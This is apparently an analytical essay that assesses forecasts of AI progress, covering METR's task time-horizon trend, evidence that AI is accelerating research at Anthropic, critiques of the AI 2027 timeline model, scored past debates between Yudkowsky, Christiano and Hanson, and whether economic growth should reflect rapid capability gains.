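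METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic fits to data from models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. A forecaster who relied on that result would have expected the doubling time to stay constant just as it was getting shorter, so choosing the best-fitting curve would not have solved the problem either.

### How much the measure can bear

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled contractors attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

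Individual readings also became very imprecise as the test sets ran short of tasks that were hard for the models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours from its existing tasks were unreliable, which is why the new task set mattered.

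Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This difference can't explain the recent speed-up, because models had already passed the easier range by early 2025. After that, steady gains in ability should have made the horizon grow more slowly.

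Lewis (2026) makes a deeper objection in *General capability*. Nobody has a scale on which each step is an equal gain in AI capability, as each degree on a thermometer is an equal change in temperature. Without one, whether progress looks like it is accelerating depends as much on the scale as on the AI. The objection is correct, and it limits what any of these curves can show about general capability. It matters less for forecasting when models will complete a particular kind of task, because that date is the same on every scale.

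The tasks themselves are cleaner than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style estimates with data from inside AI companies. In the company data, agents had an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

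Naam also says that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly, but this result depends on the success rate he chose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's curve to them, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. The 80 percent estimates extend the curve well beyond the data, but they agree with Naam's figure. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

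OpenAI cautioned that staff may also have handed over harder work as the models improved, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, repeats this caution. If they did, the true improvement was larger.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Causal modellers such as Yudkowsky predicted that progress would run ahead of its old trend once AI did part of the research. The best evidence on this comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

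The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, a very uncertain figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

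AI's contribution to AI research explains little of the initial acceleration, though it may explain why the faster pace has continued. Most of the fall in the time horizon's doubling time, from seven months to under four and a half, had happened by mid-2025, before AI was contributing much to research. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR thought that causes other than AI also played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025.

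Outsiders can't check the second claim properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam adds that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

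Other companies have seen less acceleration. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt. iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 index points a year at OpenAI since August 2025. That is 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024, though the two versions of the index differ.

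The time horizon can grow rapidly even when Epoch AI's index rises at a steady rate. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months. Google's result is therefore evidence against a recent speed-up, but not against rapid exponential progress.

Whether it also counts against the feedback depends on how large an effect the theory implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If each normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps its old pace, doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, making them L times as fast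 speeds up methods by only √L, so

overall speed-up = ½ + ½√L

Researchers would have to work nine times as fast (L = 9) to double overall progress, and Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Doubling researchers' speed makes overall progress only 21 percent faster, which might not show up in a year of noisy index scores. The steady trend in Google's index scores is therefore good evidence that its researchers are not working ten times as fast, but it doesn't rule out that AI has doubled their speed.

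Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and individual gains don't add up to a faster company. Her figure also depends on giving labor and compute equal shares. If labor's share is only a third, the same doubling would require researchers to be 27 times as fast, and either the measured speed-up or its attribution to AI would become hard to believe.

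### AI 2027 and the curve behind it

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, combines a trend with a causal model. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. One of its timeline models extended the trend in METR's horizon to the point where AI could replace the best programmers, and accounted for AI speeding up research along the way. In the model's faster version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the last.

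In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, argued that this assumption was producing the result. The arithmetic supports him. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

which never exceeds 10d. With d = 4.5, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Suppose a forecaster has overestimated today's horizon a thousandfold, so that the target is 20 doublings away instead of 10. The date moves from 29 months ahead to 40. On an exponential curve, the same mistake would move it from 45 months to 90. A forecast that hardly responds to the current level of AI is getting most of its content from the shape of the curve.

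Kokotajlo's team justified the shape by arguing that an AI that can do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential. Titotal replied that this doesn't show when growth would depart from an exponential or how sharply. The data didn't help in early 2025, since METR's exponential fitted them better than a hyperbola.

The record since then has been uneven. *tdko's Shortform* interprets the scenario's faster curve as predicting an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, which one commenter there called strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about 2025, but Naam dates a four-hour horizon to Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months late. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given less than an hour by then. For November 2026 the curve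 predicted tasks of several months, while Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The scenario was again too fast on task length, but it was too slow on research speed, where Mowshowitz judges METR's twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

In December 2025 the project replaced its forecasting model. The new one still used METR's time horizon, which the project called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*), but tied it to the computing power and research behind each AI model instead of to the calendar. It then simulated how research would speed up as AI automated programming and later the choice of experiments, and how scarce compute and new ideas getting harder to find would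 limit that speedup. Its dates for fully automated coding were about three years later than the old model's, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

The project's 2026 update added other anchors alongside the time horizon, and the project moved its forecasts earlier again after METR's report. Kokotajlo told readers that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz disagrees with the project and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also warns that small changes in an assumed acceleration can move the date a long way. To its credit, the project has updated its model on new evidence at each step. But its dates have moved later and then earlier within a year, which is a reason not to treat the current ones as precise.

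### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Forecasts from several hundred people offer a broader test than those of one team. At the start of 2025, the forecasting group AI Digest asked that many people to predict benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI by the end of the year. Epoch AI later reviewed the results and found that the typical forecaster had been fairly accurate about capabilities, though somewhat too optimistic about several benchmarks. The typical revenue forecast was only about half of the roughly $30 billion a year that the leading companies reached.

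Forecasters could extend each benchmark's recent scores by a year, so this is a success for methods close to trend extrapolation, at a horizon where such methods should work well. The revenue forecasts show that knowing how capable the models would be wasn't enough to predict what customers would pay for them. Economic effects arrived faster than expected in this case, which is evidence against assuming that they always lag.

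### Smooth trends or sudden jumps

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated whether AI would improve smoothly. Christiano gave a causal reason to expect trends to hold. He argued that before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. As the money at stake grows, companies compete to find every improvement, so they are unlikely to leave a huge one undiscovered. He therefore expected investment and capability to rise along fairly predictable curves, even if the curves became very steep.

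Yudkowsky doubted that the competition was so efficient. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, he argued, yet only humans went to the moon. He also cited Fermi's reactor as an example of sudden change. A technical score might also improve smoothly while what the system could do jumped. He complained that people decide which curve mattered only after seeing the outcome.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which they disagreed and that would resolve soon, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. Christiano gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at one of the contests. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more.

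In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won on gold, and the event to which Christiano had given 4 percent didn't happen. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold would justify a shift of this size, and said that it might raise his own estimate of a sudden takeoff from about 30 percent to 50.

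That is a small update, because both of them thought the event unlikely. The result also fits Christiano's general view that progress is gradual better than it fits his specific forecast. Systems from Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, one point short of gold, so mathematical ability did pass through the intermediate stages, but much sooner than he had expected. The horizon METR measures has also grown steadily, and faster than expected.

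A smooth trend is less reassuring than people often think, because a quantity that doubles every few months can transform the world with no break in its curve. Mother Jones reports that by November 2026 Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

There has been more time to test the claims in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about self-improving AI. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched the debate for side predictions that later events could test, and scored them. ("Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI's sudden rise in capability.) Most of the scores concerned four disagreements.

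| Disagreement in 2008 | What happened | Closer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, was promising | Systems that learned from data overtook it | Yudkowsky |
| Whether software copies of human brains would come before capable AI | AI came first | Yudkowsky |
| Whether clever algorithms would matter far more than computing power | Progress needed enormous computing power | Hanson |
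| Whether one project's improvements would be of little use to others | Methods spread quickly between companies | Hanson |

In the retrospective, 1a3orn judged that Hanson did slightly better overall, but acknowledged that a different weighting could produce a tie or a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn also took the result as support for Hanson's advice to use concepts that have already predicted something.

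The advice doesn't follow easily from the table. Hanson's forecast of brain copies was central to his picture of the future, and giving it more weight could reverse the verdict. It also isn't clear that he won the other two by using better-tested concepts. Yudkowsky has drawn almost the opposite lesson, saying that reality turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position had been. He points to systems that gained broad abilities from simple designs and training, without the large stock of specialized tools that Hanson had expected.

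None of the four questions tests the main claim either, which was that one AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. METR's findings at Anthropic now give some support to the mechanism Yudkowsky described. But the setting looks more like Hanson's, because researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, in a company that spends heavily on compute and has close competitors. Cotra thinks the feedback could compound extremely rapidly from here, and if that happens in one company first, the 2008 scores will matter very little.

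### Fast trends and ordinary growth

The world economy was still growing by about 3 percent a year in 2026. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that those who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while their opponents look at capability trends and listen to people in the industry. Both sides are extrapolating from real data.

The first camp can point to Naam's figures. If agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, companies still need people to divide up the work, check it and deal with the failures. On this reading, ordinary growth shows that benchmarks exaggerate how useful the models are. Moll and Imas's doubts about growth above 10 percent are easier to defend with Naam's figures than with METR's.

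The other camp answers that the gains should still be small at this stage. Suppose AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy by 30 percent. Output then rises once, by about 1.5 percent. Spread over five years, that adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary economic fluctuations would hide. In the models of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu, growth becomes explosive only when AI can replace workers across most of the economy, which nobody thinks it can do yet.

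This answer is reasonable, but it implies that GDP would give little warning, and Christiano and Yudkowsky made opposite predictions about whether it would. In 2018 Christiano thought a slow takeoff was likely, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on GDP small until very late, perhaps until AI no longer needed the human economy. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, there is no time left for Christiano's four-year doubling, and growth will have looked normal almost until then. If output is growing by 3 percent a year several years after AI research is fully automated, the economists who doubted explosive growth will have much the better case.
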